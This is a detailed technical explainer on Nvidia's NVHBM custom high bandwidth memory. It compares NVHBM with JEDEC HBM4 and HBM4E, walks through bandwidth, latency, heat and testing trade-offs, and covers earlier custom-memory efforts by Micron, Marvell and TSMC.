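# NVHBM: Nvidia's custom high bandwidth memory for AI accelerators

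## What is high bandwidth memory, and what did Nvidia announce?

NVHBM is a custom form of high bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. Nvidia, the dominant designer of those accelerators, announced it on 26 August 2026 in two posts. The shorter post, *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Expands With NVHBM Custom High-Bandwidth Memory*, claims up to 30% more memory bandwidth, 15% lower HBM power and up to 25% more area for computing on the processor die than with standard HBM4E, the next version of ordinary HBM. The longer post, *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Brings NVHBM to Next-Generation AI Infrastructure*, is for engineers and describes NVHBM as a technology for the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of a memory stack. NVHBM is a component for customers of NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its network and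 server racks, and does not replace HBM on the open market.

Nvidia has named only one customer, Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit. Almost nobody else may buy the memory, according to *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026). Nvidia owns no chip factories, so one or more of the three big memory makers (Micron, SK hynix and Samsung) will build the memory it designs, as Patrizio (2026) explained in *Nvidia unveils alternative high bandwidth technology to bolster AI cards*. For that reason, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* described Nvidia as not really competing with the memory vendors.

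Weng (2026), in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, classed NVHBM as an extension of existing custom HBM, meaning HBM with a base die designed for a particular customer or processor. This fits Nvidia's own account, which describes changes to the base die and to the connection between the stack and the processor but mentions no change to the memory dies above.

### The parts of an accelerator package

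A large language model consists of billions of learned values, called weights, which the processor reads from memory repeatedly as it generates text. The processor also reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. When this data arrives more slowly than the processor can use it, the processor's arithmetic circuits sit idle. Engineers call such work memory-bound, and a faster processor speeds it up very little.

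HBM delivers data faster by using many wires over a very short distance. In its product brief for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, Micron lists the elements of this design as a wide bus, vertical stacking, and packaging that places the memory close to the processor.

The DRAM dies sit at the top of a stack. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as a small electric charge. Through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes, run vertically through the dies and carry data and power between them and the base die. In ordinary HBM, the base die has a fairly simple function. It gathers the signals from the vertical connections, contains test circuits, and passes data between the DRAM and the outside.

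The stack and the processor die sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The circuits that send and receive signals over this wiring are called a PHY (short for physical layer). Each stack has a PHY on its base die, and the processor has a matching one along its edge.

The memory controller sits behind the processor's PHY and turns the processor's requests into the timed commands that DRAM needs. For each request, it opens the right row of cells, waits a set time, reads or writes the data, and closes the row. It also refreshes the cells before their charge leaks away. In conventional designs, the controller takes up space on the processor die that designers would rather use for arithmetic circuits. NVHBM moves the controller into the base die and connects the two dies through a narrower interface of Nvidia's own.

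Several companies traditionally share the design work. The memory maker designs the DRAM dies and the base die and sells the finished stack. The accelerator company, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, designs the processor die, including the controller and the processor's PHY. It can also license the controller and PHY from design firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, which both sell them for HBM4. A packaging firm, very often the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, then makes the interposer and mounts everything on it. TSMC calls its process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

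The base die has recently become more like a processor chip. In *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, 권 (2026) reported from Samsung's October earnings call that the company's contract-manufacturing division builds its HBM4 base die in a 4-nanometre process. Chip companies usually use processes of that class for processors. A base die made this way can hold much more demanding circuits than signal relays, and a memory controller is an obvious candidate.

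### What JEDEC standardises

When one company makes the memory and another makes the controller, they need an agreed interface. JEDEC, an industry body with more than 360 member companies, defines it, and published the HBM4 standard, JESD270-4, in April 2025. The standard sets the interface at 2,048 bits wide, with each data connection carrying up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s). It divides the interface into 32 channels, which take commands independently of one another. That makes each channel 64 bits wide, and each splits into two 32-bit pseudo-channels. The large number of channels allows the processor to have many unrelated reads and writes under way in the same stack at once.

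JEDEC also specifies the choice of supply voltages, the permitted stack heights (4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies) and the capacity of each die (24 or 32 gigabits). The largest stack the standard allows has 16 dies of 32 gigabits each, which makes 512 gigabits, or 64 gigabytes (GB). The HBM4 interface is compatible with existing HBM3 controllers, so a designer can build one controller that works with both.

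A standard HBM4 interface gives an accelerator company a choice of supplier, since its processor can in principle take stacks from any of the three makers. The company still has to test and qualify each maker's product in its own package, which is slow. Nvidia advertises NVHBM partly as a way to reduce this work by using one base-die design validated with several memory makers.

AMD, Google and Meta, which all design their own accelerators, endorsed HBM4 in JEDEC's release. Nvidia helped define the standard interface that NVHBM departs from. Barry Wagner, a director of technical marketing at Nvidia, chaired JEDEC's HBM subcommittee when HBM4 came out. The NVHBM interface is narrower and uses a custom PHY, so a processor designed for one kind of stack would presumably not accept the other.

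### How to calculate bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that can cross the interface each second. For one stack, the calculation is short:

bandwidth (GB/s) = interface width (bits) × data rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

A pin is one data connection, and dividing by 8 converts bits into bytes. At the speed in the standard, HBM4 has a peak bandwidth of 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), per stack. Real programs get somewhat less because the DRAM sometimes has to pause transfers to refresh its cells or switch between rows.

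HBM's high bandwidth comes mostly from its wide interface. A chip of GDDR, the memory on ordinary graphics cards, has a 32-bit interface. Even at 32 Gb/s per pin, four times the HBM4 rate, it would deliver 32 × 32 ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s, a sixteenth of what one HBM4 stack delivers.

An accelerator carries several stacks, and their bandwidths add up. Nvidia's Rubin processor has 288 GB of HBM4 and up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory* (Mujtaba, 2026). Its successor, Rubin Ultra, will double the design and have room for 16 stacks, which implies that Rubin has eight. Each Rubin stack therefore supplies up to about 2.75 TB/s. Spread across 2,048 pins, that is roughly 10.7 Gb/s per pin (2,750 × 8 ÷ 2,048), about a third above JEDEC's figure.

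The formula means a designer can reach the same bandwidth with many slow wires or fewer fast ones, a trade-off that matters for NVHBM. Many wires take up a long stretch of the processor's edge and require an expensive interposer. Fast wires need more complex circuits at both ends, and keeping the signals clean gets harder as the speed rises.

JEDEC has standardised a version of HBM4 with fewer wires, called SPHBM4. Its interface is 512 bits wide, a quarter of the usual width, as Shilov (2026) reported in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*. Each connection has to run at about 32 Gb/s to match HBM4's 2 TB/s, but manufacturers can mount the stack on a cheaper organic substrate and leave out the silicon interposer. The DRAM dies are the same as in HBM4, and only the base die is different. The JEDEC system therefore allows a narrow interface on a new base die. Nvidia's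 connection is also narrower, so each of its wires has to run faster to maintain the same total bandwidth.

### HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E

AMD began developing HBM in 2008, and SK hynix built the first chip in 2013, the year JEDEC adopted HBM as a standard. The original version ran 1,024 data connections at 1 Gb/s each, for 128 GB/s per stack. Over the next decade, memory makers raised the speed of each connection roughly tenfold but kept the interface 1,024 connections wide. HBM4 was the first generation to widen it. An E after the generation number marks a faster revision with the same width.

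| Generation | Interface width | Data rate per pin | Peak bandwidth per stack | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,024 bits | 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s | about 1.2 TB/s | in volume production |
| HBM4 | 2,048 bits | 8 Gb/s in the standard; 11.7 Gb/s in Samsung's product | 2 TB/s; 3 TB/s | in mass production |
| HBM4E | 2,048 bits | 14 to 16 Gb/s | 3.6 to 4.1 TB/s | samples with customers |

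HBM3E is the mature product. All three makers were shipping it in volume in April 2026, according to Siemens (2026), whose software division sells chip-design tools. A stack holds 24 GB with eight DRAM dies or 36 GB with twelve. Siemens gives a typical speed of 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s, and up to 12.4 Gb/s for the most advanced versions.

HBM4 is now overtaking HBM3E. Samsung began mass production and shipment of HBM4 in February 2026, at 11.7 Gb/s per pin, and says it can raise the speed to 13 Gb/s. By the third quarter, HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, after sales more than tripled in three months. SK hynix was slightly behind, but said on its October earnings call that it expected HBM4 to pass HBM3E in both shipments and revenue during the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*). It also said its HBM4 yields, the share of finished stacks that work, were quite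 stable and better than planned.

HBM4E, the memory against which Nvidia makes all its comparisons, is not yet in mass production. Samsung (2026) announced on 29 May that it had begun shipping samples of a 12-layer version. SK hynix began shipping its own 12-layer samples in June, with the same top speed of 16 Gb/s and power efficiency more than 20% better than its previous product (DIGITIMES, *SK hynix Ships Samples of 12-Layer Next-Gen 'HBM4E'*). Its stack holds 48 GB and keeps HBM4's 2,048-bit width (HotHardware, *SK Hynix Fires Back In The AI Memory Race*). In October SK hynix reported that customers' qualification tests were on schedule. Samsung plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half. The accelerators that companies are installing today use HBM4 or HBM3E, so Patrizio's description of HBM4E as "the current standard" is premature.

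It is unclear whether HBM4E is a standard. In June 2026, Ersa Electronics' *HBM4 compared to HBM4E* (2026) stated that no unified JEDEC standard for it existed and that specifications varied by maker. Ersa sells components and is not an authority on JEDEC's work, but the makers' published figures do differ. Two months later, Nvidia's engineers compared NVHBM with "the JEDEC HBM4e standard". JEDEC may have settled a specification in between, or Nvidia may mean the HBM4 interface at a higher speed.

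The comparison depends on the pin speed assumed for standard HBM4E, which Nvidia didn't give in either post. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Ships World’s First HBM4E 12-Layer Sample, Solidifies Memory Technology Leadership* gives a range of 14 to 16 Gb/s per pin and a bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s, which matches the formula's result at 14 Gb/s. At 16 Gb/s, the same stack would reach 4.1 TB/s, about 14% more. That difference is nearly half the 30% improvement Nvidia advertises over standard HBM4E.

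## How does NVHBM differ from standard HBM4E?

NVHBM moves the memory controller from the processor into the memory stack, which changes what crosses the interposer. With standard HBM4E, the processor sends timed DRAM commands to the stack over JEDEC's wide bus. With NVHBM, it sends plain requests for data over a die-to-die link, which connects chips in one package and need not follow the memory standard.

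Nvidia has confirmed very little else. It has not published the number of lanes (data connections) in the link, their speed, or any figures for latency or base-die temperature. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026), a simulation study from the University of California, Riverside, is the best public guide to the size of the effects. It compares several ways of dividing an HBM4 controller between the processor and the base die. The study models ordinary HBM4 at 8 Gb/s per pin with a link chosen for the study, so its results indicate rough proportions and not NVHBM's actual values.

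### What the memory controller does

A DRAM die stores its bits in banks, each of which is a grid of rows and columns. Before the die can read from a bank, it has to open, or activate, a row by copying the whole row into a strip of amplifiers. Reads from an open row are quick, but the die must close that row before opening another in the same bank, and every step has a minimum waiting time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, twice as many as an HBM3E die, according to *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on a Micron talk at the chip-design conference. A stack of 16 such dies has 4,096 banks, and the controller has to track them all.

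Yogananda and Li divide the controller into five parts. A front end receives each request and translates its address into a channel, bank, row and column. Queues and buffers hold the waiting requests and their data. The scheduler, which requires most of the skill in controller design, picks the next command. A good scheduler groups requests for the same open row and keeps other banks busy while one bank opens or closes a row. It must also obey every timing rule, because a command that arrives too early can corrupt data.

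The maintenance engine refreshes the cells and protects them against RowHammer, a fault in which repeatedly opening one row disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. In the Riverside model, refreshing a bank blocks it for 280 nanoseconds. Taller stacks have more banks to maintain, so maintenance commands take up 0.4% of the available command slots in a stack of four DRAM dies and 1.63% in a stack of sixteen.

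The last part corrects errors. HBM has had two layers of error correction since HBM3, as Micron explained in its talk. The DRAM dies correct some errors internally, and each 256-bit access also carries 16 extra bits for a separate system-level check.

### One read request through each design

In standard HBM4E, the memory controller is on the processor die. When a compute core needs to read a value that isn't in the processor's caches, it sends the controller a request. The controller translates the address and queues the request until the right bank is free. The processor's PHY then sends an activate command over the interposer and, after the required delay, a read command. On the base die, a second PHY receives both commands and passes them up the through-silicon vias (TSVs). The DRAM die opens the row and sends the data down to the base die, which returns it to the processor across the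 wide bus. The controller then checks the data for errors and delivers it to the core.

With NVHBM, the core sends the same request, but the processor die does much less to handle it. An adapter on the processor die packs the address into a short message and sends it over the link. The controller on the base die unpacks the message, translates the address, queues the request and issues the activate and read commands directly up the TSVs. The DRAM die responds as before. The base die then packs the data into a reply, and the adapter matches that reply to the original request.

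This is the general path in custom HBM. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *StreamDQ*, describe the same sequence for a design from SK hynix, with the link first, then the controller in the base die, then the TSVs and the DRAM. Nvidia hasn't published a full breakdown for NVHBM, and the controller doesn't have to move in one piece. Yogananda and Li tested two designs with a narrow link, one of which leaves some of the controller's functions on the processor:

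| Function | Standard HBM4E | Scheduler moved | Whole controller moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address translation | processor die | processor die | base die |
| Data buffers | processor die | base die | base die |
| Choice and timing of commands | processor die | base die | base die |
| Refresh and RowHammer protection | processor die | base die | base die |
| System-level error correction | processor die | processor die | base die |
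| What crosses the interposer | timed DRAM commands and data | requests and data | requests and data |

Nvidia refers only to moving "the memory controller" into the stack. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes a single Nvidia design covering the controller, the interface and the link protocol. Both accounts suggest the arrangement in the last column, though neither rules out some address translation or error checking on the processor.

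A narrow link doesn't require moving the controller off the processor. JEDEC's narrow SPHBM4 keeps a command interface between the processor and the stack. Yogananda and Li simulated a controller that stayed on the processor and sent its DRAM commands over the narrow link, and it delivered practically the same bandwidth as the wide bus. In their model, the smaller PHY accounts for about nine-tenths of the processor area that a full move saves.

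Moving the controller to the base die changes the traffic on the link. A read from a random location usually needs three DRAM commands (close the old row, open the new one, read), and a single request can replace all three. In the simulation, the designs with the scheduler in the base die sent 26% fewer bits over the link for random traffic. They sent 12.5% more for long sequential reads, because the row was already open and one short command per read would have been enough. AI processors read model weights mostly in long sequences, so the sequential result matters more for AI workloads. Nvidia could reduce the overhead by having each request fetch more than the simulated 32 bytes, but it hasn't published its message format.

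Counterpoint Research points out that the move also lets Nvidia optimise the link for speed instead of compatibility. Because Nvidia designs both ends, the link no longer has to work as a JEDEC memory bus.

### Fewer lanes, each running faster

The arithmetic follows from the bandwidth formula. Suppose that standard HBM4E runs its 2,048 data connections at 12.8 Gb/s:

2,048 × 12.8 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,277 GB/s, or about 3.3 TB/s

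A link with a third as many lanes as standard HBM4E, about 683, would have to run each lane three times as fast, at 38.4 Gb/s, to match its bandwidth. To carry 30% more, it would need about 50 Gb/s per lane. These numbers are only illustrative, since Nvidia hasn't published the lane count or speed.

Nvidia's claim that the PHY and its supporting circuits shrink by up to 67% is not enough to work out the lane count, because area and lane count need not fall in proportion. Counterpoint Research considers this the one figure that can be checked, reasoning that it follows from the number of pins. But in the Riverside model, the link has half as many data lanes as the wide bus, and its PHY on the processor is about 75% smaller.

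Marvell, which has also designed custom HBM, has published an example with 1,024 lanes at 32 Gb/s, for a total of 4.1 TB/s (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). Yogananda and Li assumed the same number of lanes and speed but reserved half the lanes for each direction, which limits reads to 2 TB/s. The wires of a standard HBM bus alternate between reads and writes, so a read-heavy program can use nearly all of the bandwidth for reads. AI processors read far more than they write, so the same advertised total would be less useful to them on a link with separate lanes for reads and writes. Nvidia hasn't said which kind of link NVHBM has.

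Each bit lasts about 78 trillionths of a second at 12.8 Gb/s, but only 26 trillionths at 38.4 Gb/s. At the higher speed, reflections and interference from neighbouring wires blur one bit into the next. Shilov lists three remedies for the same problem in SPHBM4: circuits that compensate for the distortion, a training routine that tunes each lane, and error correction on the command lines. Shortening the signal path also helps, and Marvell cut the distance across the interposer from 6.5 mm to 1.5 mm.

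Nvidia uses a private link instead of an open standard such as UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express). *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024) explains that UCIe defines how chips in one package connect, including the physical layer, the protocol and a procedure that tests each connection at start-up and repairs faults. Nvidia gives up the benefits of a shared standard but can tune the circuits for one short connection between two known dies.

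The main potential gain is energy efficiency. Yogananda and Li compare a UCIe-compliant link that used 0.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit with a research link by Nvidia engineers that used 0.19. Part of the gap comes from the UCIe link's higher speed, 32 Gb/s per wire compared with 25.2. The UCIe standard's target is 0.3 picojoules per bit, so a good standard link might come much closer to Nvidia's result. Nvidia hasn't said whether NVHBM uses anything like its research link.

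### Where can the extra bandwidth come from?

The DRAM stack limits how much data a faster link can deliver. If the DRAM dies send 3.3 TB/s to the base die, a link with a capacity of 5 TB/s will be idle a third of the time. Yogananda and Li simulated every design with identical TSVs inside the stack, so moving the controller did not change the bandwidth between the DRAM and the base die.

The connections inside the stack are difficult to speed up, so memory makers have mostly added more TSVs in each generation, as Samsung explained in a talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The extra TSVs take up area on every die. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's HBM4 reached 13 Gb/s per pin with four times as many TSVs and a circuit that compensates for manufacturing differences between the stacked dies.

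Since Nvidia has announced no change to the DRAM dies or the TSVs, the likeliest explanation for its bandwidth claim is that HBM4E DRAM can already run faster than the standard interface in Nvidia's comparison. Whether that is enough for a 30% gain depends on Nvidia's undisclosed baseline:

| Assumed speed of standard HBM4E | Standard bandwidth | Bandwidth with 30% more | Equivalent speed on a 2,048-bit bus |
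|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Gb/s | 3.1 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 15.6 Gb/s |
| 12.8 Gb/s | 3.3 TB/s | 4.3 TB/s | 16.6 Gb/s |
| 14 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s | 4.7 TB/s | 18.2 Gb/s |
| 16 Gb/s | 4.1 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s | 20.8 Gb/s |

The 16 Gb/s samples from Samsung and SK hynix could provide the full 30% increase only if Nvidia's baseline is about 12.3 Gb/s or lower. This is plausible because Shilov expects HBM4E to run at 12 to 12.8 Gb/s. If Nvidia started from 14 or 16 Gb/s, it would need faster DRAM or more TSVs than the memory makers have announced.

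The samples already reach 16 Gb/s over a standard bus, but that speed is harder to use in a real product because thousands of signal and power connections have to share a small area in the package. At a packaging conference covered by Ahmad and colleagues, Samsung estimated that HBM4E could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and presented a design for speeds of up to 12 Gb/s. Intel simulated HBM4E on its own packaging technology and found usable signals at every speed it tried, up to 16 Gb/s. A narrower link would make it easier to use the DRAM's full speed, but Intel's result suggests that a standard bus might eventually allow this too. NVIDIA's engineers are vague on this point, writing that higher HBM speeds increase usable bandwidth "within a given package budget".

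In the simulation, bandwidth with the scheduler in the base die stayed between 99.5% and 100.1% of what a scheduler on the processor achieved over the same link. This gives little support for better scheduling as another source of extra bandwidth, though it could conceivably help because real programs never reach the peak.

Sharing a stack between several processor dies helped much more. When two dies each had a fixed half of a channel and only one of them was busy, half the bandwidth went unused. A shared controller in the base die raised throughput by up to 72% in that case. A shared controller on the processor side came within 1.1% of the same result, so the gain comes from sharing, not the controller's location. Sharing didn't raise throughput when both dies were equally busy. Nvidia hasn't mentioned shared stacks for NVHBM.

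### Heat under the DRAM

Extra heat in the base die is a problem because DRAM cells leak charge faster when they are hot, and most of the base die's heat has to pass through the DRAM dies to reach the cooler on top. *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (2025) reports that heat moves much less easily up through a stack than sideways within a die, and that taller stacks develop larger temperature differences. The HBM4 standard requires more frequent refreshes at high temperatures, which leaves less time for reads.

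The controller adds little heat. In the Riverside model it uses 0.49 watts and the link uses far more, so the stack's temperature depends mainly on the link's efficiency. Yogananda and Li started from a 16-high stack whose hottest DRAM die was at 85°C under load. With a link at 0.6 picojoules per bit, the temperature rose to 89.5°C, still under the operating limit of 95°C. At 0.3 picojoules it fell to 82.8°C, because the new link wasted less energy than the wide bus it replaced. At 0.4 picojoules it did not change. Extending the same calculation to the 0.19 picojoules of Nvidia's research link gives about 80°C. These temperatures assume fixed cooling and a slower memory than HBM4E, but they show that moving the controller can make a stack either hotter or cooler.

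The memory makers treat heat as a serious but solvable problem. Samsung called the thermal effect of moving the controller manageable in its Hot Chips talk, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It was more worried about the interface circuits (PHY), where it expects power density to rise from 0.5 watts per square millimetre in standard HBM4E to more than 2.0 in standard HBM5 as the circuits shrink and speed up. Samsung's solution is a Heat Path Block, which carries heat away from the hot spot and lowers the peak temperature by more than 35% when it covers over half of the PHY.

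SK hynix similarly places a cooling component that conducts heat but not electricity in the area of the die-to-die PHY, aiming to reduce thermal resistance by more than 30%, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Jeong and colleagues at SK hynix simulated a custom stack with the controllers and the link in the base die and found that it stayed within its thermal budget. Micron listed more advanced base-die functions, taller stacks and busier DRAM among the causes of rising heat, and pointed to liquid cooling and better bonding between the dies as remedies.

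These different cooling methods could complicate Nvidia's plan to use one base-die design across several suppliers. The design would have to accommodate each supplier's method or work without any of them.

Nvidia's only claim about heat is that lower HBM power leaves thermal headroom for computing. Lower total power doesn't guarantee a cooler base die. In the Riverside model, a link that uses between 0.40 and 0.45 picojoules per bit would save energy overall but still warm the base die slightly, because moving the controller there from the processor also moves its heat. Nvidia would have to publish DRAM temperatures under load to settle the question.

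### Latency

In both designs, a read crosses the interposer once on the way out and once on the way back. The die-to-die link adds time at each crossing because its circuits pack data into messages, send them over fewer wires and unpack them at the other end. Yogananda and Li assumed a delay of 10 nanoseconds each way, and reads on an otherwise idle system took 20.1 to 22.8 nanoseconds longer than with the wide bus.

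That assumption may be too pessimistic for a good link. *Chiplets on Wheels* gives a latency of less than 2 nanoseconds for sending and receiving over UCIe, though that may leave out some of the buffering around the link. Shilov expects SPHBM4's more complex PHY to add a few nanoseconds. Nvidia has published no latency figure for NVHBM.

A small delay has a limited effect on most AI work because the processor can send many requests before the first reply arrives. Each HBM4 channel carries 64 GB/s at full speed, so an extra 20 nanoseconds requires another 1,280 bytes in transit per channel, or 40 more requests of 32 bytes each. The simulated controller could handle 128 requests per channel at once, so it kept its full bandwidth. When Yogananda and Li raised the delay to 40 nanoseconds each way, full bandwidth would have required about 160 extra requests, more than the controller could hold,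 and throughput on long sequential reads fell to between 84% and 93% of the wide bus.

A longer delay hurts performance more when each read depends on the result of the previous one, because the processor can't send those requests in advance. This happens when a program follows a chain of pointers through a large data structure, but rarely when it reads model weights.

### Testing and repair

A faulty memory stack is expensive once it is inside a package. If one DRAM die fails, the whole package has a reliability problem. Memory accounts for about 90% of the silicon in a typical accelerator package, according to Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni, quoted from the company's talk in *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026). *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) notes that data from large cloud companies show HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures.

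Memory makers test finished stacks before shipping them. SK hynix tests each stack while it is still on a wafer, so that a defective one doesn't ruin an expensive interposer. With a standard stack, the test equipment can send DRAM commands as a processor would. A controller in the base die sits between the tester and the DRAM, so the design needs either a path around the controller or a built-in tester. The maker also has to check the controller and a much faster link, and a fault in either can make a stack of good DRAM dies useless.

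The base die also has room for better test circuits. Samsung plans to put built-in test equipment into custom base dies, along with sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing. A conventional stack has a limited number of spare cells on each DRAM die. Samsung also proposes adding fast memory (SRAM) to the base die, which several channels could share and which could replace failed cells anywhere in the stack. Custom HBM might therefore be easier to repair, though harder to test at first.

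In standard HBM, the processor performs the system-level error check, so it can catch errors that arise in the DRAM or on the way to the processor. If that check moves to the base die, it happens before the data crosses the link to the processor, so the link needs separate protection.

Nvidia validates the base die with memory makers, which covers part of the testing. The company has published nothing on how NVHBM detects faulty lanes, repairs cells or divides error correction between the dies.

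### Less control for the XPU designer

A company that designs its own memory controller can adapt it to its software by choosing how to spread addresses over the channels, how long to keep a row open and which requests go first. With NVHBM, the controller is in a base die that Nvidia designs for several customers. A customer that finds a bottleneck in the scheduler can't fix it in its own next chip and has to ask Nvidia to change the base die.

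Nvidia could leave some of this control with the customer and still keep most of the area saving. In the Riverside model, keeping address translation and error correction on the processor reduced the saving from 16.85 to 15.58 square millimetres per stack. Nvidia could also provide settings that customers can adjust, as many commercial controllers do. It hasn't said whether it does either.

The loss could matter more as designers find new uses for the base die. Jeong and colleagues propose adding small circuits to it that expand compressed model weights as the processor reads them. In their simulations, this sped up text generation by up to 2.2 times compared with software methods. The design needs a new circuit beside each controller and a particular arrangement of data across the channels. An XPU company with its own custom base die could build it, but an NVHBM customer would need Nvidia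 to add it.

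## Is the idea new?

Engineers have put memory controllers underneath stacked DRAM since at least 2011, when Micron demonstrated a prototype. Marvell, which designs custom chips for cloud companies, announced a version for HBM in December 2024, twenty months before Nvidia's announcement. By August 2026, TSMC and all three large memory makers also had plans for custom base dies. The newer part of NVHBM is Nvidia's plan to supply one base-die design to several customers through several memory makers.

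### Micron's Hybrid Memory Cube

Micron's prototype was the Hybrid Memory Cube (HMC), a stack of DRAM dies on a logic die that contained the memory controllers. Pawlowski (2011), in *Hybrid Memory Cube (HMC)*, argued that processors would have to give up direct control of DRAM. At the time, a processor needed a complex scheduler and followed timing rules based on the worst case across all memory makers. With HMC, it sent requests in packets over fast serial links, and the cube returned the data in whatever order was most efficient. The four-die prototype delivered 128 GB/s, about twelve times as much as a module of DDR3, then the ordinary computer memory, and used about a quarter of the energy per bit. Pawlowski also pointed out that Micron could adapt the logic die to different platforms without changing the mass-produced DRAM, which is still the basic argument for custom HBM.

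HMC usually sat on the circuit board, outside the processor's package. Designers could chain up to eight cubes for more capacity, but the signals had much farther to travel than in HBM. The serial links also used a lot of power when idle, as two AMD researchers noted on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects.

HMC lost mainly because more companies chose HBM. Fujitsu introduced a supercomputer in 2015 with the first processor to use HMC, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 447 Micron and Rambus Readying HBM2 3D Stacked Memory Products* (2020). AMD and SK hynix brought out HBM on AMD's graphics chips, and Samsung gave up waiting for HMC and began making HBM too. Samsung and SK hynix had both joined the consortium behind HMC, but by 2017 Micron was practically the only HMC supplier, as EEJournal's *HBM vs. HMC* (2017) reported. HBM had two suppliers and a standard from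 an independent body. Processor companies could also adopt it more easily, because they could keep their own controllers and the familiar DRAM commands.

Micron dropped HMC in August 2018. In *Micron notes shift in high-performance memory strategy*, Schlapka (2018) described HMC as a success whose main projects were reaching maturity and said Micron was now investing in HBM.

None of these accounts cites the controller's location as a cause of poor performance. The supply problem is more relevant to NVHBM, since HMC had a shared specification and several memory makers in its consortium but still ended up with one real supplier. Nvidia is in a stronger position than Micron was because it plans to use the same technology in its own future GPUs, which would give memory makers a very large buyer.

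### Marvell's custom HBM

On 10 December 2024, Marvell (2024) announced a custom HBM architecture for XPUs, the accelerators that companies such as Amazon and Google design for their own use. It named Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners and said it was also working with its cloud customers. The design replaces the wide JEDEC interface with a smaller, faster serial link, which leaves room on the base die for "HBM support logic". Marvell didn't specify in the press release whether this meant the memory controller, but it described the controller as part of the base die in a blog post.

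Marvell's claims resemble Nvidia's, though the two companies measure different things:

| | Marvell, December 2024 | Nvidia, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | up to 25% saved | up to 25% more for computing |
| Power | up to 70% less for the memory interface | 15% less for the HBM |
| Bandwidth | no percentage given | up to 30% more per stack |
| Memory capacity | up to 33% more, from extra stacks | no increase announced |
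| Baseline | standard HBM interfaces | standard HBM4E |

The power figures could describe similar savings. If the interface used about 21% of all HBM power, cutting the interface's power use by 70% would lower the total by 15%.

Marvell and Nvidia add bandwidth in different ways. Marvell makes each interface smaller so that more stacks fit along the processor's edge. Going from six stacks to eight would increase capacity by 33%, and total bandwidth by the same percentage if each stack kept its speed. Nvidia instead claims more bandwidth from each stack.

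Marvell defines its area figure loosely. In the press release, the 25% refers to the silicon in each die, but in a blog post about the market for custom HBM, it refers to the space inside the chip package. Marvell also presents extra computing circuits and extra stacks as uses for the same saved space, so a designer probably couldn't get the maximum of both. All of these numbers are Marvell's own estimates.

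Marvell has published more about its link than Nvidia has about its own. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* gives the Marvell link's bandwidth as 20 terabits per second for each millimetre of die edge. That is nearly ten times the 2.05 terabits that Yogananda and Li used for a standard HBM4 interface at 8 Gb/s per pin.

Marvell planned to tune the memory to each customer's chip. It might use the saved space to make the processor die smaller and cheaper in an AI chip for a small urban data centre, or to fit more memory interfaces into a chip for a large training cluster.

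No publicly named product has followed. Marvell's product page, *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, repeats the company's claims without identifying a chip or a customer. In June 2025 Marvell announced a different kind of custom memory, an SRAM design for use inside the XPU, according to Counterpoint Research's *Marvell Pioneering Drive into New Era of Cloud Optimized Silicon*. Marvell published its custom HBM idea well before Nvidia, but has not yet shown that it works in a finished accelerator.

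### Custom base dies from TSMC and the memory makers

TSMC presented its own approach, C-HBM4E, at a forum in Amsterdam in November 2025. Figures from GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design firm, help explain the interest. The PHY needs 11 square millimetres and 6 watts for HBM3E, but 15 square millimetres and 9 watts for HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*. Bandwidth rises faster than area or power, so HBM4E is more efficient overall, but each stack still takes more of both from the processor.

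A C-HBM4E stack keeps the standard HBM4E DRAM dies and changes only the base die. In the simpler version, the customer keeps the JEDEC interface and adds circuits or caches behind it. In the more ambitious version, the base die contains the memory controller and a custom die-to-die link, as in NVHBM. TSMC would make this base die in N3P, one of its 3-nanometre processes. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) reported TSMC's claim that N3P is twice as power-efficient as the DRAM processes memory makers have used for base dies.

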